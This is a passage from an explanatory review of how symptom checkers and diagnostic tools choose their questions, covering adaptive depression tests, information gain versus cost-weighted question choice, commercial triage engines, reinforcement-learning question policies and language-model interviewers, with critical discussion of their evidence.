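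Financial interests made the argument more bitter. After Carroll criticised the CAT-DI in an earlier letter, its developers replied that he was the one with the conflict of interest, since he owned a competing paper scale, though he had declared this. In November 2013 five of the developers apologised in the journal for not disclosing their own shares in a company that owned the rights to the test. *insider trading…* (1boringoldman, 2013), a blog post by a harsh critic of the team, reproduces the apology. This is a good reason to give more weight to studies by people without a stake in the test, though it doesn't show that the test is inaccurate.

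### What later studies found

The CAT-DI went on sale as part of a set called the CAT-MH. *Without Wasting a Word* (Gibbons and deGruy, 2019) reports that similar tests for anxiety, mania, substance misuse and suicidality were available online by 2019.

*Effects of Remotely Delivered and Web-Based Interventions on Depression Severity*, a 2026 trial that used the depression test as its main measure, cites correlations of 0.90 with both the PHQ-9 and the CES-D, and 0.79 with a scale that clinicians fill in. These strong correlations support the test as a measure of severity. They also mean that the PHQ-9, a nine-item paper form, ranks people in nearly the same order as the 12-item adaptive test. Because the adaptive test is longer, its advantage over the PHQ-9 has to come from precision, particularly among people with mild symptoms, for whom a short fixed form has few suitable items.

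Evidence on diagnosis is thinner. *The Current State and Validity of Digital Assessment Tools for Psychiatry* (2022) lists a study by Achtyes and colleagues that checked the CAD-MDD against a structured clinical interview. The review puts question marks against the time between the two and whether the interviewers were unaware of the test results. An interviewer who knows the score may be inclined to agree with it.

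A 2016 study by a team that included Gibbons gave the test to emergency-department patients twice. According to the blogger 1boringoldman, only four of the ten people with a moderate or severe result got the same category again. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion. But a tiny change in score can move someone near a boundary into a different category, so a test can measure severity precisely and still categorize the same person inconsistently.

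The score limits for the labels have also changed. *A Novel and Integrated Digitally Supported System of Care*, a treatment study, counted depression scores below 50 as normal until June 2019, then lowered the limit to 35 on the developers' advice. A person who scored 40 would have been labelled as having no notable symptoms in May and mild depression in July, with the same answers. The 2026 trial still uses 50.

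Other teams have built adaptive depression tests and found similar savings. *Development and Validation of an Item Bank for Depression Screening* simulated a test for Chinese patients using a 68-item bank. The test needed 11.5 items on average to reach a standard error of 0.3, and 4.4 to reach 0.5. *Development of computer adaptive tests to assess the psychological status* (2025) covers people with an eating disorder or type 2 diabetes. Eight items reproduced the results of a 57-item bank covering the past week with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation with the HADS, a separate depression scale, was 0.69, which is lower partly because the questionnaires differ.

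### Several possible diagnoses

Someone with chest pain doesn't have a position on a single scale. They may have strained a muscle, or have acid reflux, or be having a heart attack, and the tool has to find questions that tell these apart. The usual measure of its uncertainty is entropy. If the conditions have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The result is in bits. Two equally likely conditions give an entropy of one bit, the uncertainty in a coin toss, and a certain diagnosis gives zero. A question's information gain is the average fall in entropy it is expected to bring:

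$$\text{gain}(Q) = H - \sum_{x} P(x)\,H(\text{after answer } x)$$

A hypothetical patient has chest pain, and the tool currently assigns a probability of 70% to a muscular cause, 28% to reflux and 2% to a heart attack. The entropy of this distribution is 0.99 bits. The tool can ask one of two questions.

Question A is whether the pain gets worse when the person presses on the spot. The answer would be yes for 80% of people with a muscular cause, 10% of those with reflux and 10% of those with a heart attack. Question B is whether the person is also sweating and short of breath. The answer would be yes for 5% of people with a muscular cause, 5% of those with reflux and 60% of those with a heart attack. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each cause after each possible answer.

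| Cause | Before | After "yes" to A | After "no" to A | After "yes" to B | After "no" to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscular | 70% | 94.9% | 34.1% | 57.4% | 70.8% |
| Reflux | 28% | 4.7% | 61.5% | 23.0% | 28.3% |
| Heart attack | 2% | 0.3% | 4.4% | 19.7% | 0.85% |
| Entropy in bits | 0.99 | 0.31 | 1.16 | 1.41 | 0.93 |

The probability of a yes to A is 59%, so the average entropy after A is 0.59 × 0.31 + 0.41 × 1.16 = 0.66 bits, an information gain of 0.33 bits. The probability of a yes to B is only 6.1%, and the average entropy after B is 0.96 bits, a gain of 0.03 bits. A's information gain is about ten times B's, so A is the better question by this measure.

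The entropy row shows that a yes to B increases uncertainty, because three causes are now plausible instead of mostly one. Yet this is the answer that should send the person to hospital. The problem is that entropy gives doubt between a pulled muscle and heartburn the same weight as doubt about a heart attack.

### Questions that change the advice

Alternatively, the tool can choose questions by how much they improve its decision. Suppose it either sends the person to an emergency department or tells them to stay at home. Let a missed heart attack count as 100 units of harm and a needless emergency visit as 10. If the probability of a heart attack is $p$, the expected harm is $100p$ from staying at home and $10(1-p)$ from going to hospital. The two are equal at $p = 10/110$, so referral has the lower expected harm when $p$ is above about 9%.

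A question's value of information is the expected loss of the best advice now, minus the average expected loss of the best advice after the answer. At a probability of 2%, the best advice is to stay at home, with an expected loss of 2.0. Question A moves the probability to 0.3% or 4.4%. Both are below the 9% at which the advice would change, so neither answer changes the advice and the question's value of information is zero.

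A yes to B raises the probability of a heart attack to about 20%, and the tool refers the person to hospital. Among 1,000 people like this one, 20 are having a heart attack. Twelve of them say yes to B and go to hospital, along with 49 people who don't need to. The other eight say no and stay at home. With a penalty of 10 for each unnecessary visit and 100 for each missed heart attack, the total is 49 × 10 + 8 × 100 = 1,290, or 1.29 per person, compared with 2.0 without the question. B is therefore the safer question, although it provides almost no information.

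These results depend on how heavily each error is weighted, and a team has to write those weights down before it can say which question is best. With the numbers above, one missed heart attack counts as much as ten needless visits, but many doctors would weigh it far more heavily. If it counted as 1,000 units, referral would be the better choice whenever the risk was above 1%, and the tool would send all of these people to hospital unless an answer cleared them. A would then be the better question, because a yes to it lowers the risk to 0.3%. A tool that asked only A would miss two heart attacks per 1,000 people and cause 392 needless visits, while one that asked only B would miss eight and cause 49.

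Questions can also have value together that they lack alone. At the original costs, A has no value as an opening question, but after a yes to B it can change the advice, because a yes to A as well lowers the risk to 4%. A program that looks only one question ahead can't detect this until it has asked B. This example shows the danger of setting costs carelessly, since the calculation now favours sending home a person with chest pain who is sweating and breathless, as long as the spot hurts when pressed.

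### A wrong answer to the right question

Everything so far assumes that people understand the question. A man having a heart attack might be sweating heavily but answer no to "sweating and short of breath" because his breathing is fine and he thinks the question requires both symptoms. The tool would then lower his estimated probability of a heart attack from 2% to 0.85% and tell him to stay at home.

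He would have got the same advice if the tool had never asked the question, because 2% was already below the threshold. But after the wrong answer, it takes stronger evidence to raise his estimated risk of a heart attack. From 2%, a later symptom five times as common in heart attacks as in the other two conditions would raise the estimate above 9%. To do the same from 0.85%, the symptom would have to be about twelve times as common. He has also heard from a medical tool that his symptoms don't look serious.

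The figure of 60% for question B should take people like him into account. If the developers take it from doctors' examinations, it will probably be too high for patients' own answers. Suppose only 30% of people with a heart attack say yes when they answer on their own phones. The question then cuts the expected cost only from 2.0 to 1.89, but the tool still calculates it as 1.29. Asking about sweating and breathlessness separately would have helped this man, and so would a rule that refers anyone with chest pain who reports either one.

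### How working systems choose

Few companies publish how their tools pick questions. The most detailed account is *SmartTriage* (Valmianski, Frost and colleagues, 2020), in which researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, describe its pre-visit questionnaire. The patient types a reason for the visit, a language model matches it to one of 337 complaints, and the patient confirms the match. The patient then answers questions from a script that doctors helped to write for that complaint. For 269 of the complaints, machine learning picks further questions when the script runs out, up to a fixed total.

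The program has more than 3,000 random forests, one for each combination of complaint, age band and sex. Each forest has 100 trees that predict the diagnosis from symptoms. To choose a question, the program sends the patient's answers so far down every tree in the matching forest. Each tree stops at the first symptom the patient hasn't given information about, which counts as one vote for asking about that symptom. The program then asks about the symptom with the most votes.

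Rules written by people then correct the choice. If the selected question is how long the patient has had ankle pain, but the patient hasn't reported any, the program can ask whether they have ankle pain instead. Doctors also removed questions that made statistical sense but would seem odd to a patient, such as asking people with insomnia about coughing because of a link to sleep apnoea.

The symptoms near the top of a tree are those that best split its training cases, so the votes will tend to resemble information gain and favour common diagnoses in the same way. Valmianski and colleagues strengthened this bias by dropping, for each group of patients, any diagnosis that appeared fewer than 100 times and letting the forest predict only the 50 most common of the rest. This makes the forests easier to train, but a rare and dangerous condition in a young patient may then play no part in choosing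 the questions, so the script has to cover the danger signs. The model that suggests diagnoses at the end doesn't have this limit, but it can only use the answers that the patient has given.

The training data come from 25 million primary care visits. Software extracted the symptoms from doctors' notes, so the forests learned from what doctors wrote rather than from how patients answer questions. The team says the two may differ a lot, both in how people interpret a question and in how many symptoms they report, and planned to retrain on patients' own answers. The diagnoses are also imperfect. For example, a doctor who wants to prescribe antibiotics for a cough may enter a different code from one who doesn't.

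Adding the patient's medical history raised the forests' AUC for predicting the diagnosis from 0.737 to 0.747. The improvement was larger for old people and for chronic conditions. The paper doesn't compare the chosen questions with the script alone, so it doesn't show how much the machine learning contributed. Trying the method in SmartTriage was fairly safe, though, because every patient who used it saw a medical professional within 24 hours.

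Infermedica, the company behind Symptomate, sells its question engine to other developers. According to the engine's manual, *Diagnosis*, the developer's app sends the person's age, sex and all the answers so far. The engine returns the next question, a ranked list of conditions, a signal when it is time to stop, and a warning if something looks like an emergency. The formula for choosing questions is secret, and the company limits how many conditions the engine returns so that nobody can reconstruct its model.

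In its default mode, Infermedica's engine balances the length of the interview against the accuracy of the list. In "triage" mode, it puts a safe level of care ahead of an accurate list and ends the interview as soon as the answers suggest an emergency. Whoever builds the app chooses the mode, and with it the choice between questions A and B. Infermedica's manual has no figures for how often the two modes give different advice.

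The manual also describes two ways to handle misunderstandings. People can answer "don't know", which the engine handles differently from "no", and developers can switch on explanations, such as how to take a temperature. An app that turned every skipped question into a "no" would give the engine false evidence. The engine also never selects questions about where the person lives or has travelled. The developer has to add them, and an app without them may mistake a tropical infection for flu.

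K Health, an American company, trained its app on the records of Maccabi, an Israeli health fund with over two million members. Koren, Souroujon and colleagues (2019), several of whom worked for the company, write in *A patient like me* that the program picks the best next question to understand the symptoms and to rule out serious conditions. They don't give the rule for choosing it, or say how much weight serious conditions get. With each answer the program narrows down a group of past patients with similar symptoms, age and history, and at the end it shows what doctors diagnosed in that group.

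Users answered 22 questions on average, in about three minutes, and more than 80% of those who began got past question 20, a much better completion rate than symptom checkers are known for. In one striking case, picked by the company's own researchers, a pregnant 26-year-old woman with stomach pain got appendicitis as the top result after 22 questions. She had surgery three hours after reaching the emergency room.

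The paper's accuracy figures are weaker than they look. Of 1,085 Maccabi members who answered a follow-up message, 82.4% said that the app's conditions agreed with their doctor's final diagnosis, as did 85.4% of 130 patients at a practice in Alabama. But fewer than one in a hundred of the app's more than 200,000 completed dialogues led to a reply. Respondents had to have seen a doctor, which excludes anyone who stayed at home because the app wrongly reassured them. The training data also include only people who went to a doctor. Because the app lists several conditions, it has several chances to match the diagnosis. The paper gives no separate result for serious conditions, which the questions are supposed to rule out.

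Researchers describe more openly how academic prototypes choose questions, but there is much less evidence for these prototypes. *Interactive Symptom Elicitation for Diagnostic Information Retrieval* (Ruotsalo and Lipsanen, 2018) scores each symptom by how likely it is given the answers so far, and adds a bonus for how uncertain that estimate is. For a person with fever and a headache, a program that asked only about likely symptoms would keep confirming a cold. With the bonus, it also asks about a stiff neck, which could point to meningitis. Because the bonus doesn't account for danger, whether the program catches a dangerous disease depends partly on luck.

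They tried it on 12 people who each had a diagnosis from a doctor in the past six months. Before any questions, from the symptoms people typed, the correct diagnosis had a median rank of 4.5 in the list. After five questions it had slipped to 11.5, and after 20 it was up to 2.5. With so few people, the improvement could easily be chance. The drop at five questions matters for anyone who quits early, since for them the interview may have made the list worse. (Researchers have since had language models choose questions by information gain as well.)

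Even when a tool's rule for choosing questions is secret, a reviewer can observe which questions it asks. The reviewer can write a dozen cases of heart attack, stroke and meningitis, answer as those patients would, and note at which question the tool reaches the danger signs, if it does. The reviewer can then repeat each case with one key answer wrong. If the tool still sends most of these patients to hospital, it can tolerate a misreading like the sweating man's.

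## Training a program to ask by trial and error

A formula such as information gain scores questions one at a time, so it can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together. Around 2016, researchers began trying reinforcement learning instead. In this method, a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that led to higher rewards, without being told which questions are good.

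### What earns a reward

*Context-Aware Symptom Checking for Disease Diagnosis Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Kao, Tang and Chang, 2018) describes the simplest version. The state, which is all the information the program has, is a list of symptoms, each marked "yes", "no" or "unknown". At each step, the program either asks about one symptom or names a disease, which ends the consultation. A correct diagnosis earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Repeating a question earns −1 and also ends the consultation.

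To keep consultations short, some teams subtract a small cost for every question. Kao and colleagues instead multiply the final reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, once for each question. If $\gamma$ is 0.95 (an invented value), a correct diagnosis is worth 0.95 after one question and 0.74 after six. The program should therefore ask another question only if

$$\gamma \times (\text{chance of being right after asking}) > \text{chance of being right now}$$

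If the program now names a muscular cause for the hypothetical patient with chest pain, it will be right 70% of the time. Asking whether the spot hurts when pressed raises that to 81%, because the program would switch to reflux after a "no". With the 0.95 discount for asking another question, 0.81 becomes 0.77, which is still above 0.70, so the question is worth asking.

Asking about sweating and shortness of breath does not raise the program's chance of naming the right cause. Even after a "yes", a muscular cause is the most likely at 57%, so the program would name it anyway. Asking the question only discounts the reward, so a well-trained program will never ask it. The reward is no lower for missing a heart attack than for missing a pulled muscle.

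### One simulated consultation

An untrained program asks questions more or less at random, so it practises on simulated patients rather than real ones. Kao and colleagues simulated patients from SymCAT, a public database of 801 diseases that gives the probability of each symptom. The simulator picks a disease and gives the patient each of its symptoms at random, with the probability listed in the database. A simulated patient with a common cold, for example, has an 85% chance of a cough and an 82% chance of a sore throat. The program learns one of the patient's symptoms at the start and has to ask about the rest.

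In one test consultation, the simulated patient had a kidney stone and reported frequent urination.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Prostate symptoms? | No |
| Painful urination? | No |
| Pain in the side? | Yes |
| Fever? | No |
| Blood in the urine? | Yes |
| Nausea? | Yes |

The program then named a kidney stone, followed by a urinary tract infection, a problem during pregnancy, a sprain and acne. (Acne explains none of these answers, so the bottom of such a list deserves little trust.)

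In training, a neural network estimates the future reward of each possible action. After each step, the training algorithm moves the estimate for the action taken towards the discounted estimate for the best next action. Over many consultations, the reward for a correct diagnosis raises the estimates for the questions that led to it. Kao and colleagues trained on ten million batches of 128 samples each.

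### From 73 diseases to 400

Tang and colleagues (2016) built the first program of this kind. They trained 11 separate models, one for each part of the body, according to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019). The patient's opening complaint decided which model ran the whole consultation, so the program could not find a disease that belonged to a different body part.

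Kao and colleagues, who had all worked on the 2016 program, added a master model that chooses a body part again before each question. In the kidney stone case, which the 2016 program got wrong, the new program asked about general symptoms, then the chest, then the back. They also adjusted the final list for age and sex. Among diseases that depend strongly on these, the share of cases with the correct disease in the top five rose from 76% to 84%. But for a simulated man over 75 with osteoporosis, the program had ranked the correct disease first, and the adjustment for sex removed it from the list.

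*REFUEL* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2018) addresses a different problem, which is that almost every question gets a "no". Each simulated patient has about three of more than 300 possible symptoms, and the program is given one of them at the start. An untrained program asks at random, so it almost never finds another symptom or receives a reward to learn from. With 400 diseases, a plain trial-and-error program found an average of 0.01 further symptoms per patient and put the right disease first in 0.7% of cases.

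Their solution was to give the program a bonus for each symptom it finds. They also trained the same network to guess the patient's full list of symptoms from the answers so far, which pushes it towards questions whose answers reveal several other symptoms. With 400 possible diseases, the program then put the right disease first in 44% of cases and among the first five in 67%, after 8.4 questions on average. The table compares the three designs on patients simulated from SymCAT.

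| Design | Right disease first, of 73 | Questions | Right disease first, of 255 | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body-part model per consultation (2016) | 48% | 7.2 | 21% | 6.9 |
| New body part chosen before each question (2018) | 64% | 7.2 | 26% | 5.0 |
| Bonus for finding symptoms (2018) | 69% | 7.5 | 51% | 8.1 |

A slight change in the reward can teach these programs unexpected behaviour, so Peng and colleagues avoided a direct penalty for each question. They chose a type of bonus that, by a known theorem, doesn't change which question policy is best. They then altered the bonus at the end of the consultation, without theoretical justification, because that worked better. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the version they tested.

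All these designs used one network both to ask and to diagnose. *Efficient Symptom Inquiring and Diagnosis via Adaptive Alignment* (Yuan and Yu, 2021) separates the two jobs, as several earlier teams had done. One network learns by trial and error which questions to ask. A second network, a classifier, estimates the probability of each disease after every answer. The program stops asking when the entropy of these probabilities falls below a threshold it has learned for the most probable disease.

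Yuan and Yu's program loses 1 point for each question it asks, but gets back 0.7 if the answer is "no" and 1.7 if it is "yes". A "yes" therefore earns it 0.7 points overall, close to the 1 point for a correct diagnosis. It also gets a bonus for any fall in entropy. Yuan and Yu set the refunds by intuition and report that small changes to them made little difference. The program put the right disease first in 69% of cases with 200 diseases (9 questions) and in 56% with 400 (10 questions).

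On a second dataset, which they built from articles on the health website MedlinePlus, the figure was 96% for 893 diseases after only 3.4 questions. This is less impressive than it sounds because the simulated patients' "symptoms" include the medical tests listed in the article on their disease. In their sample consultation, the program asks about "blood tests" and gets a "no", then asks about a complete blood count, which is a blood test, and gets a "yes". Questions like these help identify the article, but a person at home couldn't answer them.

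### Ruling out severe conditions

All of these programs learned to name a single disease. A doctor who has only talked to a patient usually keeps a differential diagnosis, a short list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and asks further questions to rule out the dangerous ones. *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset of about 1.3 million simulated patients, each with such a list. It covers 49 conditions related to cough, sore throat or breathing problems. The patients come from a medical knowledge base that the telemedicine company Dialogue had compiled from more than 20,000 papers, and the lists come from the company's rule-based diagnosis system.

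The researchers trained Yuan and Yu's design on these patients in two ways, first to predict the disease and then to predict the whole list. One test patient, a 79-year-old woman with a collapsed lung, first reported symptoms that got worse with exertion. The program trained to predict the disease asked five questions, all about pain or the affected area, and listed inflammation of the heart muscle and a collapsed lung as possible diagnoses. This counted as a success because the list included the collapsed lung. But the list left out angina and heart attack, which a doctor would want to rule out first in a woman of that age. The doctor who reviewed the programs called this one the worst of the four.

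The program trained on the whole list asked 17 questions, including ones about breathlessness, fever, smoking and earlier collapsed lungs. Its list of diagnoses put the collapsed lung fourth, after two kinds of angina and a possible heart attack. The doctor rated it among the best but would still have asked more questions.

The same group then designed a program around this idea. In *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning* (2022), they describe CASANDE, which earns four extra rewards in training:

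1. Early in the consultation, it earns more when an answer changes its list a lot, which encourages it to consider many conditions.
2. Later on, it earns more as its list gets closer to the reference list.
3. It earns a reward whenever it rules out a severe condition that isn't on the reference list.
4. At the end, it earns more for a good final list, especially one that includes the severe conditions that belong there.

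| Program | Trained to predict | Questions | Overlap with the reference list | Severe conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and Yu's design | The disease | 6.7 | 31% | 11% |
| Yuan and Yu's design | The whole list | 25.8 | 78% | 69% |
| CASANDE | The disease | 19.5 | 31% | 11% |
| CASANDE | The whole list | 19.7 | 94% | 74% |

The last column combines how often a program keeps the severe conditions that belong on the list with how often it drops those that don't. Both programs put the right disease first about 99% of the time when trained only on the disease, so choosing by accuracy alone would have favored the versions that handle severe conditions worst.

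Nearly all of CASANDE's improvement on severe conditions came from training on the whole list, not from its extra rewards. When the researchers switched off all four rewards but kept training on the whole list, the score was 73.6%, compared with 73.9% with all of them on. This suggests that developers who want a program to account for dangerous conditions should first check whether its target answers include them.

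### Why the scores don't carry over to real people

He, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *BSODA*, trained Peng and colleagues' program on simulated patients with rare diseases and then tested it on 83 real cases. It put the right disease first for 64% of the simulated patients but only 18% of the real cases, even though it had 500 diseases to choose from in simulation and only 37 in the real cases. The paper's own program, which does not use reinforcement learning, fell from 76% to 34%. The way researchers simulate patients explains much of such a drop.

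The coin tosses are independent, so the simulator does not reproduce the way symptoms occur together in real people. Suppose half of the people with a disease have both nausea and vomiting and the other half have neither. The simulator will give a quarter of its patients both symptoms, a quarter neither, and half only one. A program trained on these patients learns to ask about both symptoms and count both answers, the same double counting that occurs when Bayes' rule is applied to overlapping symptoms.

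The simulated patients are also simpler than real ones. In Kao and colleagues' test, patients have only symptoms that the database links to their disease, so nobody with a kidney stone also has a cold or an old knee injury. Some patients have too few symptoms. Yuan and Yu point out that a SymCAT patient with cancer of the oesophagus may have only one or two vague symptoms, such as tiredness.

Diseases also appear in the training data at rates far from their real ones. Kao and colleagues draw every disease with equal probability. DDXPlus raises very low disease rates to 10% so that those diseases appear at all. It also discards any patient whose true disease is missing from the reference list, which removes some of the hardest cases. A program trained this way will overestimate how likely rare diseases are unless someone corrects its probabilities.

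Some researchers made simulated patients from records of real consultations instead. One such set, described by He and colleagues, has 710 cases from a Chinese website and covers only four childhood illnesses. Records have gaps, because a doctor asks only some of the possible questions. *Towards Causality-Aware Inferring* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that earlier simulators answered "not sure" whenever the program asked about something missing from the record. The program learns to treat such questions as useless, although a real patient could have answered them. More data of the same kind doesn't help. Lin and colleagues' simulator fills the gaps using similar patients' records.

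The pressure for short consultations adds to these problems. He and colleagues describe a 21-month-old child who was coughing up phlegm. Peng and colleagues' program asked about a runny nose, green stools, fever and excessive breathing, and diagnosed an upper respiratory infection, but the child had pneumonia. The doctor had asked about difficulty breathing and moist rales (crackling sounds in the lungs). The program would probably have done better with one or two more questions, although a parent without a stethoscope couldn't answer the one about crackles.

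The 99% accuracy on DDXPlus also looks suspicious. The company's own system, given all of a patient's symptoms at once, ranked the true disease first for a little over 70% of patients, while Yuan and Yu's design reached 99% with fewer than seven questions. Their design has most likely learned patterns in how the simulator generates patients, rather than how to diagnose real ones better. Fansi Tchango and colleagues say that models trained on the dataset need rigorous evaluation before any real use. They also warn that giving patients such predictions as final advice, without a doctor, could do more harm than good.

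### Question policies for language models

By 2022 researchers were looking for alternatives to reinforcement learning. *NeuralSympCheck* (Nesterov, Ibragimov and colleagues, 2022) reported that reinforcement learning gave the best results of the time but was hard to develop and poorly suited to large sets of symptoms. *MTDiag* (Hou, Cen and colleagues) criticized the method's dependence on elaborate rewards and its unstable training. Programs that choose from a fixed list of symptoms are now mostly of historical interest, but DDXPlus is still widely used to test diagnosis models. *H-DDx* (2025), for example, uses 730 of its patients.

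Four studies from 2026 still use reinforcement learning to train question policies, now in LLMs that write their questions in ordinary language. In *PCQC* (2026), a language model plays the doctor and questions a second one that plays the patient, for at most ten turns. In *MIND* (2026), the model chooses between asking and diagnosing in psychiatric interviews, also with a limit on turns. *MIND* defines information gain as the reduction in missing evidence.

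These models need much less practice because they start with a good deal of medical knowledge. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) uses about 37,000 simulated consultations for training, a tiny fraction of what Kao and colleagues needed. It doesn't reward collecting evidence in itself, which removes the incentive to pile up "yes" answers. But if a case includes a medical image, a correct diagnosis earns only basic credit unless the program has obtained a specialist's report on the image, which discourages lucky guesses.

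*Dr. Assistant* (2026) instead rewards each step based on how closely the model's reasoning and next question match a reference answer. A safety question can then earn a reward even if it doesn't change the diagnosis, as long as the reference includes it.

The measures used to evaluate these programs have changed less than the models. *PCQC* scores its policies by diagnostic accuracy and the average number of questions, as Kao and colleagues did in 2018. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026), a survey of language technology in emergency departments, argues that the limit there is clinicians' time, not the number of questions. The two measures have another weakness for someone using a tool at home: a program that never asked the man with chest pain about sweating and breathlessness would score the same on accuracy and better on the number of questions.

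## Language models that write their own questions

A language model can write its own questions instead of choosing from a fixed list, but in ordinary use it isn't required to ask any. Some researchers wrap the model in a program that compares several possible questions and picks the best. Others instruct the model to interview the person before it names a condition.

### One round of MedClarify

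Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, took the more elaborate approach. Their program repeats four steps until it settles on a diagnosis.

1. The language model reads the case and lists five possible diagnoses, each with a confidence score between 0.1 and 1.
2. The model writes a handful of questions. Most of them pit the top diagnosis against one of the others, looking for an answer that would count against the favourite and for its rival. One more question looks for illnesses that aren't on the list.
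3. For each question, the model redoes the list twice, once assuming that the patient says yes and once assuming no. The program scores the question from these two lists and asks the one with the highest score.
4. The program adjusts the confidence scores to fit the patient's actual answer, using Bayes' rule.

It stops after ten questions, or earlier if the top diagnosis passes 0.97 or leads the next one by more than 0.85.

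MedClarify's Bayesian step updates the old scores after every answer instead of starting again, because a language model that writes fresh scores each time tends to rely too heavily on the same few striking details and give too little weight to earlier evidence. A diagnosis that has just joined the list starts with the average of the old scores.

The score for a question has three parts:

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{gain} + 0.35 \times \text{difference} + 0.15 \times \text{spread}$$

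The gain is the expected fall in entropy, much as in older programs. The difference is large when "yes" and "no" would point to illnesses from different chapters of the International Classification of Diseases, so that one answer can rule out a whole family of conditions. The spread is higher for questions that leave several diagnoses possible, which makes the program less likely to narrow down too soon.

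MedClarify gives "yes" and "no" equal weight when it calculates the gain, however unlikely one of them is, whereas the standard formula weights each answer by its probability. For the hypothetical patient with chest pain, this lowers the gain from asking whether the spot hurts when pressed only from 0.33 bits to 0.26. The gain from asking about sweating and breathlessness falls from 0.03 bits to −0.18, because a "yes" leaves more doubt and now makes up half of the average. This makes the program less likely to ask the question that finds the heart attack, although the other two parts of the score might compensate. The lower limit of 0.1 on the confidence scores, meant to keep implausible diagnoses off the list, is another risk because it might well exclude a heart attack with a probability of 2%.

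### What the questions were worth

Wong and colleagues tested the program on 469 published cases from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), MediQ (a 2024 benchmark for medical questioning) and a set of medical exam questions called MedQA. They hid everything except the patient's main complaint and basic details such as age and sex, and ran the same open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in four ways. The figures below are the shares of cases in which the top diagnosis was correct.

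| Method | NEJM | MediQ | MedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening complaint, no questions | 8.7% | 26.0% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Plain follow-up questions | 28.0% | 41.2% | 44.3% | 37.8% |
| MedClarify's chosen questions | 36.1% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 43.5% |
| Whole case, no questions | 36.8% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 45.7% |

MedClarify beat a single answer given without follow-up questions by 26.9 percentage points, the headline figure in the paper's summary. About 21 of those points came from asking follow-up questions at all, and choosing the questions by score added the other 5.7. Scoring shortened the interviews only slightly, from an average of 9.8 questions to 9.0.

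MedClarify also came within about two points of the model that read the whole case, so better questions could have added little. Even with the whole case, the model got more than half of the cases wrong. *EviDx* (2026), which tests a similar way of organising an interview, found the same limit. Its method improved multiple-choice diagnosis, but the model's medical knowledge limited its performance when it had to name the disease without a list of options.

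A stronger model may need less help with its questions. On the MediQ cases, the scoring added 4.9 points for Llama but only 2.3 for GPT-5.1, or about three of the 129 patients. It added 7.8 for DeepSeek-R1, though, so the pattern isn't simple. Wong and colleagues also tested a version that scored questions by standard information gain alone, and it did worse than the full program. That version also lacked the Bayesian step, so the comparison can't show which part of the design helped.

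One example shows what the scoring can do. A 50-year-old man has had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. Plain questioning used most of its ten questions on his heart, lungs and chest wall, and wrongly diagnosed acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had been vomiting and whether he had drunk alcohol, and it correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis. The accuracy figures count the first result as a failure and the second as a success, but either diagnosis would have sent him to hospital. A man at home with this pain should leave for hospital before answering a second question.

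### Patients played by a language model

A language model also played the man with pancreatitis. Wong and colleagues gave this second model the full case and told it to answer only from those facts, reveal one at a time and never name the disease. If the case didn't mention weight loss, the simulated patient answered that it had no information about it. This is far cheaper than recruiting patients, and every version of the program can be tested on the same patients. But a simulated patient doesn't misread a question, forget when the pain started or give an ambiguous answer. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that these simplifications may make their results look better than they would with real patients.

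A bigger problem for a self-diagnosis tool is that these patients know their test results. In one case, MedClarify asks a 67-year-old man with a painful rash whether he has had a cold agglutinin test (a blood test for certain antibodies), then asks for the result. When the researchers hid one type of information at a time from the model, hiding laboratory findings reduced accuracy by 19.8 points, while hiding symptoms reduced it by only 7.2. MedClarify's largest improvement over plain questioning, from 20% to 57%, came in hormonal and metabolic disease, where diagnosis often depends on blood tests. Some of the 21 points gained by asking questions must therefore reflect facts that a person at home couldn't supply.

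*DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more careful simulated patient for psychiatric interviews. A simulated patient that sees its whole profile may volunteer facts nobody asked for, which makes poor questions look good. In DIPSY, one step therefore identifies which item in a hidden profile the question is about, and a separate step sees only that item and writes the reply in everyday language. If the question matches nothing in the profile, the patient denies the symptom or is unsure. Three clinical psychologists rated 46 of these conversations, giving average scores for realism and accuracy between 4.65 and 4.85 out of 5.

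Even these patients are as tidy as SymCAT's, because each one fully meets the textbook criteria for a single disorder.

### Five versions of SymptomAI

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model's questioning on real people. Between June 2025 and April 2026, Google offered a symptom-checking agent to American users of its Fitbit app. About 40,000 people enrolled, and 13,917 completed at least one conversation. The study randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the agent, which all ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and differed only in their instructions.

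| Version | What the instructions told the model to do |
|---|---|
| User-led | Respond as it normally would, keep to health and list possible conditions |
| Fixed questions | Ask set questions of the kind medical schools teach, such as when the symptoms began and what makes them worse |
| Flexible questions | Find out the same things in its own words and skip what doesn't apply |
| Free questions, running list | Ask whatever would narrow down the causes, and show its five best guesses after every answer |
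| Free questions, final list | Ask whatever would narrow down the causes, and give its five best guesses at the end |

The four interviewing versions could ask at most two questions at a time and had a limited number of rounds, typically six. The main measure was top-5 accuracy, judged against the diagnosis that participants said a health professional had given them.

Each interviewing version did significantly better than the user-led one, with accuracy 27.57% higher on average. The paper doesn't make clear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. The four interviewing versions averaged about 75%, so the user-led one scored either about 47% or about 59%. Even the smaller gap, 16 points, is large for a change made with a page of instructions. Part of the gap may come from how accuracy was measured, since the instructions for the user-led version didn't ask for exactly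 five diagnoses, and a shorter list has fewer chances to match.

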